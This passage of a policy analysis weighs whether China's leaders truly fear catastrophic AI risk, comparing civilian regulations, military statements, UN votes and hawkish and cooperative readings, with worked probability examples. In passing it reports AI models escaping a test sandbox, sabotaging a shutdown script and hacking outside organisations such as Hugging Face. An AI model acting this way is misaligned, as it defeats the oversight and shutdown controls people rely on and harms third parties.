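|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | AI "always remains under human control" | Foreign ministry, on Xi's behalf | None | Nothing specific |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "unintended issues of control" | 28 governments and the EU | None | Nothing |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | AI "vying with humanity for control" | Bodies under the internet regulator | None, but it guides standards | Nothing by itself |
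| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | "forestall loss of control" | Party leadership | Political | Nothing specific |
| Working paper on LAWS, 2022 | "no way to terminate", plus four other conditions | Foreign ministry | None (a proposal) | Weapons that meet all five conditions |
| Xi and Biden in Lima, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both presidents | Political | Handing the launch decision to a machine |
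| Jiang Bin, March 2026 | Weapons "must be put under human control" | Defense ministry | None | Relevant weapons that nobody controls |
| Shen Jian, June 2026 | "under human control at all times" | Foreign ministry | None | The same, including weapons that lose contact |

The last column shows that China uses its broadest wording on weapons only where it has no practical consequences. Taken literally, "at all times" would rule out a drone swarm that keeps attacking after losing contact, which China's proposed ban would not cover. The word "relevant" lets a diplomat use both wordings without contradiction, because China has never listed the weapons it considers relevant.

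### Who is speaking

The foreign ministry writes most of the English statements that outsiders quote. It publishes the Initiative, sends the ambassadors who speak at the UN and issues accounts of Xi's meetings. Its diplomats have to make China look responsible without conceding anything that other institutions want to keep. They can promise that a Chinese delegation will support a text but have no authority over what the PLA buys.

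The defense ministry handles military diplomacy and the press, while the Central Military Commission commands the troops. Jiang was replying to a question about the United States, and ministry spokespeople rarely announce limits on the PLA in such replies. Defense Minister Dong Jun spoke more generally in September 2026, urging countries at the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's annual defense conference, to tighten control over AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

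China's internet regulator can make binding rules for companies, but it has no authority over the army. In May 2026, it and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by an agent.

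Xi leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, so he could apply one AI safety standard to both civilian companies and the PLA. In Lima he endorsed human control over one military decision, the use of nuclear weapons. In Shanghai he spoke about AI in general terms, and the breadth of the word "AI" is the only basis for thinking he also meant the PLA.

These institutions also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. The Framework's warning about AI that copies itself and seeks power covers any developer's system, including a Chinese company's. The security officials usually warn about foreign AI. Two days before the Xiangshan commentary discussed below, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The civilian regulator therefore expresses more distrust of China's own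 systems than the ministries of defense and state security do.

China now has a practical reason for concern over catastrophic AI risk. In August 2026, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed the sandbox in which they were testing it.

### One drafting line or several beliefs

Chinese officials use approved formulas, known as *tifa*, which lower-ranking bodies repeat because departing from them is risky. Several formulas on AI can be traced from one institution to the next. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that in November 2023 Gao Lin, an official at the internet regulator, suggested using the Initiative as "a guiding framework" for new standards. According to the regulator's release notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework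 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the first Framework was meant to implement the Initiative.

The military also draws on the Initiative. Wu Qian of the defense ministry referred reporters to it in November 2023. On September 15, 2026, PLA Daily published a commentary for the Xiangshan Forum by Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institute. Xie credited the Initiative with setting the direction for global governance and warned that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. Jiang's slogans, "people-centered" and "AI for good", also appear in the Initiative. His Chinese phrase about people leading resembles the "human leadership" that World Internet Conference (2026) describes in a set of civilian ethics guidelines from May 2026.

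Repeated phrases should therefore not count as separate evidence. Suppose, as a guess, that one Chinese official's call for human control has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 for the leaders being concerned about loss of control. Five independent calls would have a combined ratio of about 3.7, raising a 50 percent estimate to 79 percent. If the other four speakers were copying the first, the ratio would stay at 1.3 and the estimate would reach only 57 percent. The right estimate is between these figures, and closer to 57 percent given the citations.

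The shared word 失控 ("loss of control") can also refer to different fears. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. Generally, it can mean that a machine stops working as its rules or operators intend, or that people lose the ability to manage it. Xie's commentary mentions runaway autonomous systems in the same sentence as biased data, which suggests a battlefield malfunction. In the Framework, the word refers to a system that competes with people for power.

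The term "control" is just as ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that in Chinese AI policy it may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control partly as preserving human judgment and power. Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment.

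The order in which the phrases appeared gives the civilian texts more weight than they would have if the phrases had simply been copied. The Framework described loss of control in 2024 and made preventing it a principle in 2025. The defense ministry used the term in March 2026. According to Arcesati, Xi's speech that July was his first known use of it for AI specifically, although in January he had applied it to future technologies in general. A slogan invented to impress foreigners would more likely have started with Xi and moved down. Instead, a concern that technical experts wrote into a domestic document seems to have moved up over two years, which is modest evidence that someone near the top found it persuasive.

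AI safety may also have moved up Beijing's agenda because addressing it became useful abroad. In the same DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group connects the change in tone to Chinese models approaching the frontier, since a country that wants to lead has to address foreign concerns. She notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the large models themselves. Sheehan and Singer likewise judged in 2025 that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

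### Where the two sets of texts meet and part

The civilian and military positions agree most clearly on the need for an off switch. The Framework includes circuit breakers, and China's 2022 working paper requires that people be able to suspend any autonomous weapon it classes as acceptable at any time. The Framework's principle that people keep the final say at critical stages also fits Xi's promise in Lima. Neither requirement depends on a theory about AI pursuing its own ends, because the risk of ordinary accidents also justifies both.

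China has published clearer duties for companies' AI assistants than for the PLA's swarms. Under the May 2026 guidelines, users should keep final authority over an AI agent's autonomous decisions, including when it books travel or edits files. No comparable public rule for Chinese weapons is known. The 2021 position paper and the 2025 white paper on arms control contain general principles, and China's proposal at the CCW would let each government choose its own measures for acceptable weapons.

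Jurisdiction partly explains the difference. Civilian regulators in most countries have no power over their armed forces, and the European Union's AI Act excludes military systems. The contrast between China's strict civilian and loose military language is therefore only weak evidence of insincerity.

China does not mention AI that gathers resources, copies itself or improves suddenly, which is the Framework's central scenario, in any of the military statements in the table. The nearest idea is the evolution criterion in the 2022 working paper, but meeting that criterion alone would not get a weapon banned. The civilian texts do not cover China's own weapons.

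Both omissions affect civilian models that the PLA adopts, and it has sought bids for systems that use DeepSeek, a civilian product. The Framework advises the company that trains such a model on circuit breakers, but no public Chinese text requires the PLA to keep a circuit breaker once it installs the model on its own network.

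## How China hawks and cooperation advocates weigh the record

Hawks and advocates rarely dispute the facts of China's military record, but they disagree about how a government that feared AI would have behaved in China's position. Nearly all of their texts discuss the nuclear statement, while hardly any mention the abstentions on autonomous weapons.

### Military choices as a guide to priorities

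Chris McGuire, who ran US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that fear of falling further behind the United States drives Beijing's choices on AI much more than fear of terrorists with powerful models. As evidence, he cites the smuggling of American chips, the copying of American models and China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control. He considers the 2024 nuclear statement sensible but does not expect another like it. Nuclear launch is probably "a class of one", he writes, because neither country would willingly give up AI's advantages in any other military field.

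Kania also distrusted statements that were not backed by actions, though she favored continued engagement with Beijing. In 2018, she wrote that China's offer to ban autonomous weapons was "unlikely to stop Beijing from building its own". In a paper for the Brookings Institution, Kania (2020) warned that the Chinese military could rush unsafe or untested weapons into service.

A worried government might still build such weapons if its rival was building them too. Suppose a Chinese leader thinks the chance of accidental war within ten years is 6 percent if both China and the United States field drones that keep attacking after losing contact, 4 percent if only the United States does, and 1 percent if neither does. He also thinks that going without the drones while the United States has them would raise China's chance of losing a war over Taiwan from 40 to 55 percent. He will probably build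 them, even though he sincerely believes they could cause a disaster, because restraint by China alone would lower the risk of accidental war by two points and raise the risk of defeat by fifteen. Yet he might accept a ban that both sides kept, which would lower the risk of accidental war by five points without putting China at a disadvantage.

A government's response to a mutual offer is therefore better evidence of its fears than what it builds alone. China has had no such offer from its main rival on autonomous weapons, because the United States rejected a ban in 2018 and was still opposing a binding treaty in November 2026. On nuclear command, Washington invited China in May 2024 to match a pledge covering both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the information behind it, and Xi accepted only the part about the decision. The argument from conduct is stronger for nuclear command than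 for drones, though McGuire does not use it.

### Rules that would bind one side more than the other

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing wants AI rules because it does not intend to keep them. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect that American law would make American companies comply with a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They argue that because China trails in advanced models and chips, it would gain from any slowdown that only its rivals observed. As precedents, they cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

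They also think that nobody could check compliance. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no difference. (According to a note in the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that contains this argument.)

The Chinese military practices what it calls legal warfare, using law to restrict an opponent or make its conduct look illegitimate. In 2018, Kania thought China might be supporting a ban on killer robots partly to put pressure on democracies in this way, because public opinion on these weapons matters more there.

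Beijing does not appear to have worked hard for a treaty on autonomous weapons, as it should have if it wanted one in order to cheat on it. It abstained on the resolutions that pointed toward a treaty, did not join Brazil's call to start negotiating, and played little visible part in the November 2026 fight over the mandate. McGuire's account fits this conduct better. He writes that China views arms control with "extreme skepticism" and that leading PLA strategists regard it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of them think that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Dodge and Hochberg credit Beijing with a strong preference for AI arms control, which is hard to reconcile with McGuire's account.

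Dodge and Hochberg's charge fits China's principles better than its votes, because a promise to renounce absolute military advantage would mostly bind the United States. The charge does not fit China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons, which is so narrow that it would not hurt rivals more than the PLA.

Whether China would cheat is less clear than either hawkish text suggests. Stokes and Remler of CNAS agree with McGuire that China has complied poorly, but Kania cites research by the political scientist Iain Johnston, who found that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control commitments that constrained it.

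MacCarthy and Schonander propose an unconditional exchange of testing methods, which would leave neither side anything to cheat on. One side could still learn too much, so Singer would keep some subjects out of the talks, including how each side tries to make models reveal sensitive data. An exchange with these limits largely answers Dodge and Hochberg's objection about civilian models. It does not help with weapons, because describing tests would not stop either side from using a drone that attacks on its own.

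### Safety talks and chips

McGuire's main evidence that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology is the Geneva meeting of May 2024, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American team there, later joined Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Bresnick (2026) worries in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the Trump administration's looser chip policy may trade a lasting technological advantage for short-term stability.

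Advocates accept much of this, and MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the talks altogether.

The complaints in Geneva are still poor evidence of whether China's leaders fear an AI disaster. The leaders want chips for economic and military reasons, so their diplomats would raise the subject either way. Later events also weaken the claim that China talks about safety only to get chips. Xi agreed to the nuclear sentence without any visible concession on chips, and he was still calling for closer coordination on AI safety three days after Washington tightened its controls in November 2026. He may have hoped for concessions later, but a government that treated safety purely as a bargaining tool would probably have withheld something.

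Beijing tries to use the talks to limit what Washington can call a security matter. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, discusses a commentary that Chinese state television posted online shortly before the September talks. The commentary asked the two sides to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition" and asked Washington to prove that any rules would apply equally to American companies. The think tank sees a possible basis for agreement, but a hawk could reasonably read the same wording as an attempt to get chip controls classified as competition.

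McGuire proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows from the eight months he estimated in the spring to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some itself. He says an agreement now would be impossible to verify, but predicts that a weaker China would comply for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. He does not explain how a better model would detect violations inside a Chinese laboratory. China's nuclear diplomacy is also a discouraging precedent. For decades China had far fewer warheads than the United States, and it responded by asking the Americans to cut first and later by building more.

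### The same standard applied to the United States

By the hawks' standard, the United States does not look worried either. It opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons and nuclear command in 2025, and declined to sign the A Coruña declaration. In early 2026, after Anthropic insisted that nobody use its models for fully autonomous weapons, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" and barred military contractors from doing business with it, according to the Kenyan news site Citizen Digital. In September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*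 (2026). A Chinese analyst could easily cite this record to argue that American talk of AI safety is a cover for dominance.

An analyst who looked only at the US administration's resistance to limits on weapons would miss its concern about what civilian models can do. In June 2026, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's most capable models off the market for weeks, and it has since run what the Center for American Progress calls a secret licensing system for advanced AI.

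Some hawks are counterexamples to the argument because they fear AI and still want their own side to lead. Dodge and Hochberg cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They write that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own" and that controlling their spread is incredibly important, yet they reject any treaty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that he still feared a race but that this did not conflict with his support for export controls, because nothing would stop either country from pushing ahead if the two were neck and neck. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

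The American votes may still reflect concern about AI risk. The United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions under Biden, whose officials raised extreme risks in Geneva. It voted against the 2025 resolution under Trump, whose vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Hawks would expect this change if votes reflect concern, but the Trump administration's general dislike of UN initiatives could also explain it.

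Defenders of the American record can also point to its openness. The Belfer Center at Harvard contrasts the Pentagon's published policy on autonomous weapons with the secrecy of other countries. China has published nothing comparable for the PLA. Mako's essay for the Lieber Institute also criticizes Beijing's secrecy, but calls it "not unlike" that of other major powers, which share little about the autonomous weapons they are building. A published policy and enforceable laws make American promises easier to trust, but they are not evidence that American leaders are more afraid of AI.

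### What the nuclear statement proves

Advocates see the 2024 nuclear statement as the best evidence that the two governments can agree. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed using it as the starting point for an official dialogue on military AI. Sandia helps design American nuclear weapons, so the proposal did not come from opponents of the military. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) welcomed the statement as a step toward AI safety but noted that it was not binding.

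The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, also lists the statement as evidence that China wants to coordinate, in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Apart from the founding of a Chinese AI safety institute, nearly everything on the list is something that Chinese officials or scientists have said or signed. One item is a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council, in which Ambassador Zhang Jun said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and asked states to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". The memo does not mention that China abstained that November on the first General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons.

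MacCarthy and Schonander's reading of the statement limits what advocates can infer from it. If each government already intended to keep people in charge of nuclear launch, the statement shows that the two can announce a policy they share. Such an announcement is useful because a government is likely to keep a promise that suits it. But the statement doesn't show that China would accept a restraint it did not already want, and a deal on autonomous weapons or early warning would require that.

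Some advocates also credit the nuclear agreement of late 2024 to the wrong meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says that it resulted from the Geneva talks that May. Those talks reportedly did not touch on nuclear decisions, and the agreement probably came out of Sullivan's contacts with Wang Yi, so it is weak evidence that AI safety dialogues lead to results.

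Events since May 2026 support the advocates more than the hawks. McGuire points out that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He thinks China lacks a comparable experience. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked outside organizations, and one of OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which resembles the hotline. The parallel is imperfect because the presidents had already agreed to a dialogue in May and no government has mistaken an AI incident for an act of war. Nothing like the test ban has followed, either. The channel lets the governments talk in an emergency without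 requiring either to give up a capability, so it does not refute McGuire's view that nuclear launch is a unique case.

### Refusing American texts and arming while worried

The argument that China's refusal of an American text is weak evidence about its fear of AI also has support from outside the advocates' camp. Herman of the Hudson Institute attributed Beijing's decision in Seoul to a general dislike of multilateral agreements, and told Fox News (2024) that the roughly thirty refusals there were not necessarily a cause for concern.

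Cooperation advocates' best evidence comes from the British AI summit in early November 2023. China joined the United States there in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI. At the same summit, Harris announced the governments that had joined the Political Declaration, an American text on military AI, and C4ISRNET noted that China was not among them. Hawks can fairly answer that the Bletchley Declaration placed no obligations on the PLA.

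If China stayed out of the Declaration because it was an American text, its absence is weaker evidence for the hawks. It is not evidence for the advocates either, because a China with no fear of AI would also have stayed out. This explanation applies only to American texts, so it cannot explain why China abstained on Mexico's resolution on nuclear command, which the United States voted against.

Advocates also argue that states seek weapons and safety at the same time. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe and both value AI for competition, which makes joint action difficult. Xiao makes the Chinese version of this case in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, which calls AI safety one of the few areas where the rivals can still cooperate meaningfully. The case has some support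 inside China's defense establishment, where CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* found that many of the experts it studied had misgivings about using insufficiently trustworthy AI in military settings. An online forum post, *China’s position on autonomous weapons*, concludes that Beijing strongly favors autonomous weapons but strongly opposes "literal Terminators".

China could plausibly be worried about catastrophic AI risk while still building military AI, but some of that worry should then show up in its weapons programs, for example as limits on which systems may update themselves after launch. No such Chinese rule is publicly known, and most of the caution in PLA writing concerns software that fails in battle. Secret rules may exist, but until there is evidence of them, outsiders cannot tell whether China is worried about catastrophic risk as it arms.

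### A China that only pretends

Advocates' evidence should also be hard to explain as pure tactics. A Chinese leadership that had no fear of AI, but wanted to look responsible, slow the Americans down, obtain chips and protect the PLA's programs, would have agreed to the nuclear sentence, because Xi was never going to let a machine order a launch. It would also warn about runaway technology when the Pentagon was in the news, support a treaty in Geneva while Russia was blocking one, and ignore the Political Declaration. Almost everything that advocates cite from the military record fits this behavior. Such a government's one clear mistake would be abstaining at the UN, where a yes vote would have earned credit with little sacrifice.

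CSET published a brief in 2023 by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner that explains why so much of the record fails this test. They describe four ways for a government to make a signal costly:

- It can tie its hands with a public commitment, including a vote in a multilateral body.
- It can pay sunk costs at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- It can accept installment costs, such as continuing verification.
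- It can pay reducible costs, which it may recover later, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

China's main signal to the United States on military AI has been the public commitment in Lima. A commitment constrains a government only if others would notice a breach, and nobody outside China could inspect the software behind a launch decision. Verification would have been much better evidence, but no American government has offered to let Chinese inspectors into its nuclear command system either.

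Some civilian decisions would be harder to explain as pretense. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models. In *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), FDD, usually one of China's harsher critics, took this as a sign of growing concern about what the models could do in cyberattacks. Restrictions would reduce the influence China gains by letting anyone download its models. But a government could also restrict exports to keep its technology from foreigners, and Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, considers it unclear which motive matters more.

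Cooperation advocates can point to other civilian evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found mounting evidence in research papers, public statements and government documents that China shared Western scientists' concerns about extreme risks. That evidence is broader than the military record, and some of it comes from people who had less reason to feign concern for a foreign audience.

The fact that Beijing benefits from talking about AI safety also doesn't prove that its leaders are insincere. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology companies using the threat from China to win military partnerships and lighter regulation, yet some of the executives who spread that message surely believe it.

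### Command, sovereignty and position

Several scholars suggest that the military record is evidence of something other than fear of catastrophe. Lim calls PLA Daily's insistence on human commanders "evidence not of institutional sincerity but of institutional commitment". The newspaper's articles show which position the PLA has repeatedly authorized, whatever its officers think. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find that Chinese writing on military AI ethics puts Party-led control and national sovereignty ahead of universal rules. Even in civilian policy, "safety" may not mean what foreigners assume. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that safety standards from China's internet regulator build the Party's control of information into AI.

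On this view, "human control" is mainly about who gives the orders. That would explain why China is firmest about nuclear launch and the decision to start a war, looser about what a drone does after an officer releases it, and hostile to rules that foreigners would enforce.

AI improved greatly between 2022 and 2025, so if China's weapons policy depended on fear of AI, China should have tightened it. Mako found that China still insisted on all five characteristics in its contributions through the 2025 sessions. Meanwhile, the civilian regulator expanded its warnings about loss of control, and Xi adopted the phrase in 2026. Diplomatic positions change slowly, and China did accept the GGE's broader description of autonomous weapons in September 2026. Still, the difference between China's civilian warnings and its military positions suggests that the military positions respond to something other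 than the danger of AI itself.

If this is right, hawks can't treat the abstentions as proof that the civilian warnings are false, and advocates can't treat the nuclear statement as a first sign of fear. Advocates can still point out that a Party that insists on commanding its army for its own reasons will probably keep a promise about who decides to start a war, even if nobody in the Politburo has worried about rogue AI. But the same reasoning gives them little hope for limits on drones.

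The Party's concern for its own power could also produce real fear of AI. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue system causing chaos across China would threaten Party rule. It thinks Beijing probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory under commercial pressure, because the Party believes it controls its own companies. Leaders with this fear would ask the Americans for restraint and offer little themselves, so to outsiders they would look very much like the cheats Dodge and Hochberg describe.

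A technical meeting might help show whether Chinese officials' concern is sincere. The report quotes Toner's advice that Washington show China what it has observed, with the Hugging Face attack as the most vivid example so far. Officials who feared an American accident would want to know how the model got out and what OpenAI had changed since. Officials who were only acting concerned would have less reason to ask and more reason to return to chips.

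### The same prior and two estimates

A worked example with invented numbers can show where the two camps disagree. None of the writers above offers any figures. Suppose a hawk and a cooperation advocate both start with a 40 percent chance that Chinese leaders' concern about catastrophic AI risk is real, or odds of 40 to 60 (0.67). Both then estimate how probable each of three observations was if the concern is real and if it is not.

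| Observation | Hawk: if real / if not | Hawk's ratio | Advocate: if real / if not | Advocate's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement | 92% / 90% | 1.02 | 80% / 40% | 2 |
| Abstentions on autonomous weapons | 40% / 80% | 0.50 | 80% / 80% | 1 |
| Non-endorsement of the Declaration | 60% / 85% | 0.71 | 85% / 85% | 1 |
| All three multiplied | | 0.36 | | 2 |
| Estimate, starting from 40% | | 19% | | 57% |

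Both start with odds of 0.67. The hawk multiplies them by 0.36 and gets 0.24, a probability of about 19 percent, while the advocate multiplies them by 2 and gets 1.33, or about 57 percent.

If the hawk adopts the advocate's ratio for the abstentions and keeps the rest, the estimate rises from 19 to 33 percent. Adopting only the advocate's ratio for the nuclear statement raises it to 32 percent, and adopting only the ratio for the Declaration raises it to 25 percent. The disagreement over the abstentions therefore accounts for slightly more of the gap than the one over the nuclear statement, and the disagreement over the Declaration accounts for about half as much as either.

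Both of the important inputs are hard to defend. The advocate's ratio of 2 implies that an unconcerned leadership would have refused the nuclear sentence 60 percent of the time, although the sentence required the PLA to give up nothing. With a ratio of 1.3, the advocate's estimate falls to 46 percent. The hawk's ratio of 0.50 implies that a concerned leadership would probably have voted for the UN resolutions, although Ukraine and Poland abstained in 2024 for reasons other than indifference to AI disasters. With a ratio of 0.9, the hawk's estimate rises to 30 percent. Making both changes reduces the gap from 38 points to 16.

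Part of the remaining disagreement may be over the meaning of "concern". An advocate who counts fear of accidental nuclear war as concern can justify a higher ratio for the nuclear statement than a hawk who counts only fear of losing control of AI.

Multiplying the ratios also treats the three observations as independent, which they are not. China's foreign ministry handles both the UN votes and the American Declaration, and a wish to avoid outside limits on the PLA would affect both. Once we know that China abstained, its absence from the Declaration is no surprise. If that absence was then 95 percent likely whether or not China is concerned about catastrophic AI risk, its ratio is 1 instead of 0.71, and the hawk's estimate rises from 19 to 25 percent. A hawk who applied the 0.50 ratio separately to each of China's six abstentions from 2023 to 2025 would double count far more and end up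 below 1 percent.

A policy of keeping nuclear launch in human hands and accepting no outside limits on anything else could account for all three observations, including the nuclear statement. Suppose a concerned leadership had a 70 percent chance of adopting this policy and an unconcerned one had a 75 percent chance. The three observations would then count as a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.93, and the estimated probability that the leadership is concerned would fall only from 40 to 38 percent. For the hawk's and the advocate's estimates to differ by much more than those two points, they would have to disagree about how likely each kind of leadership was to choose the policy, and the three observations cannot settle that.
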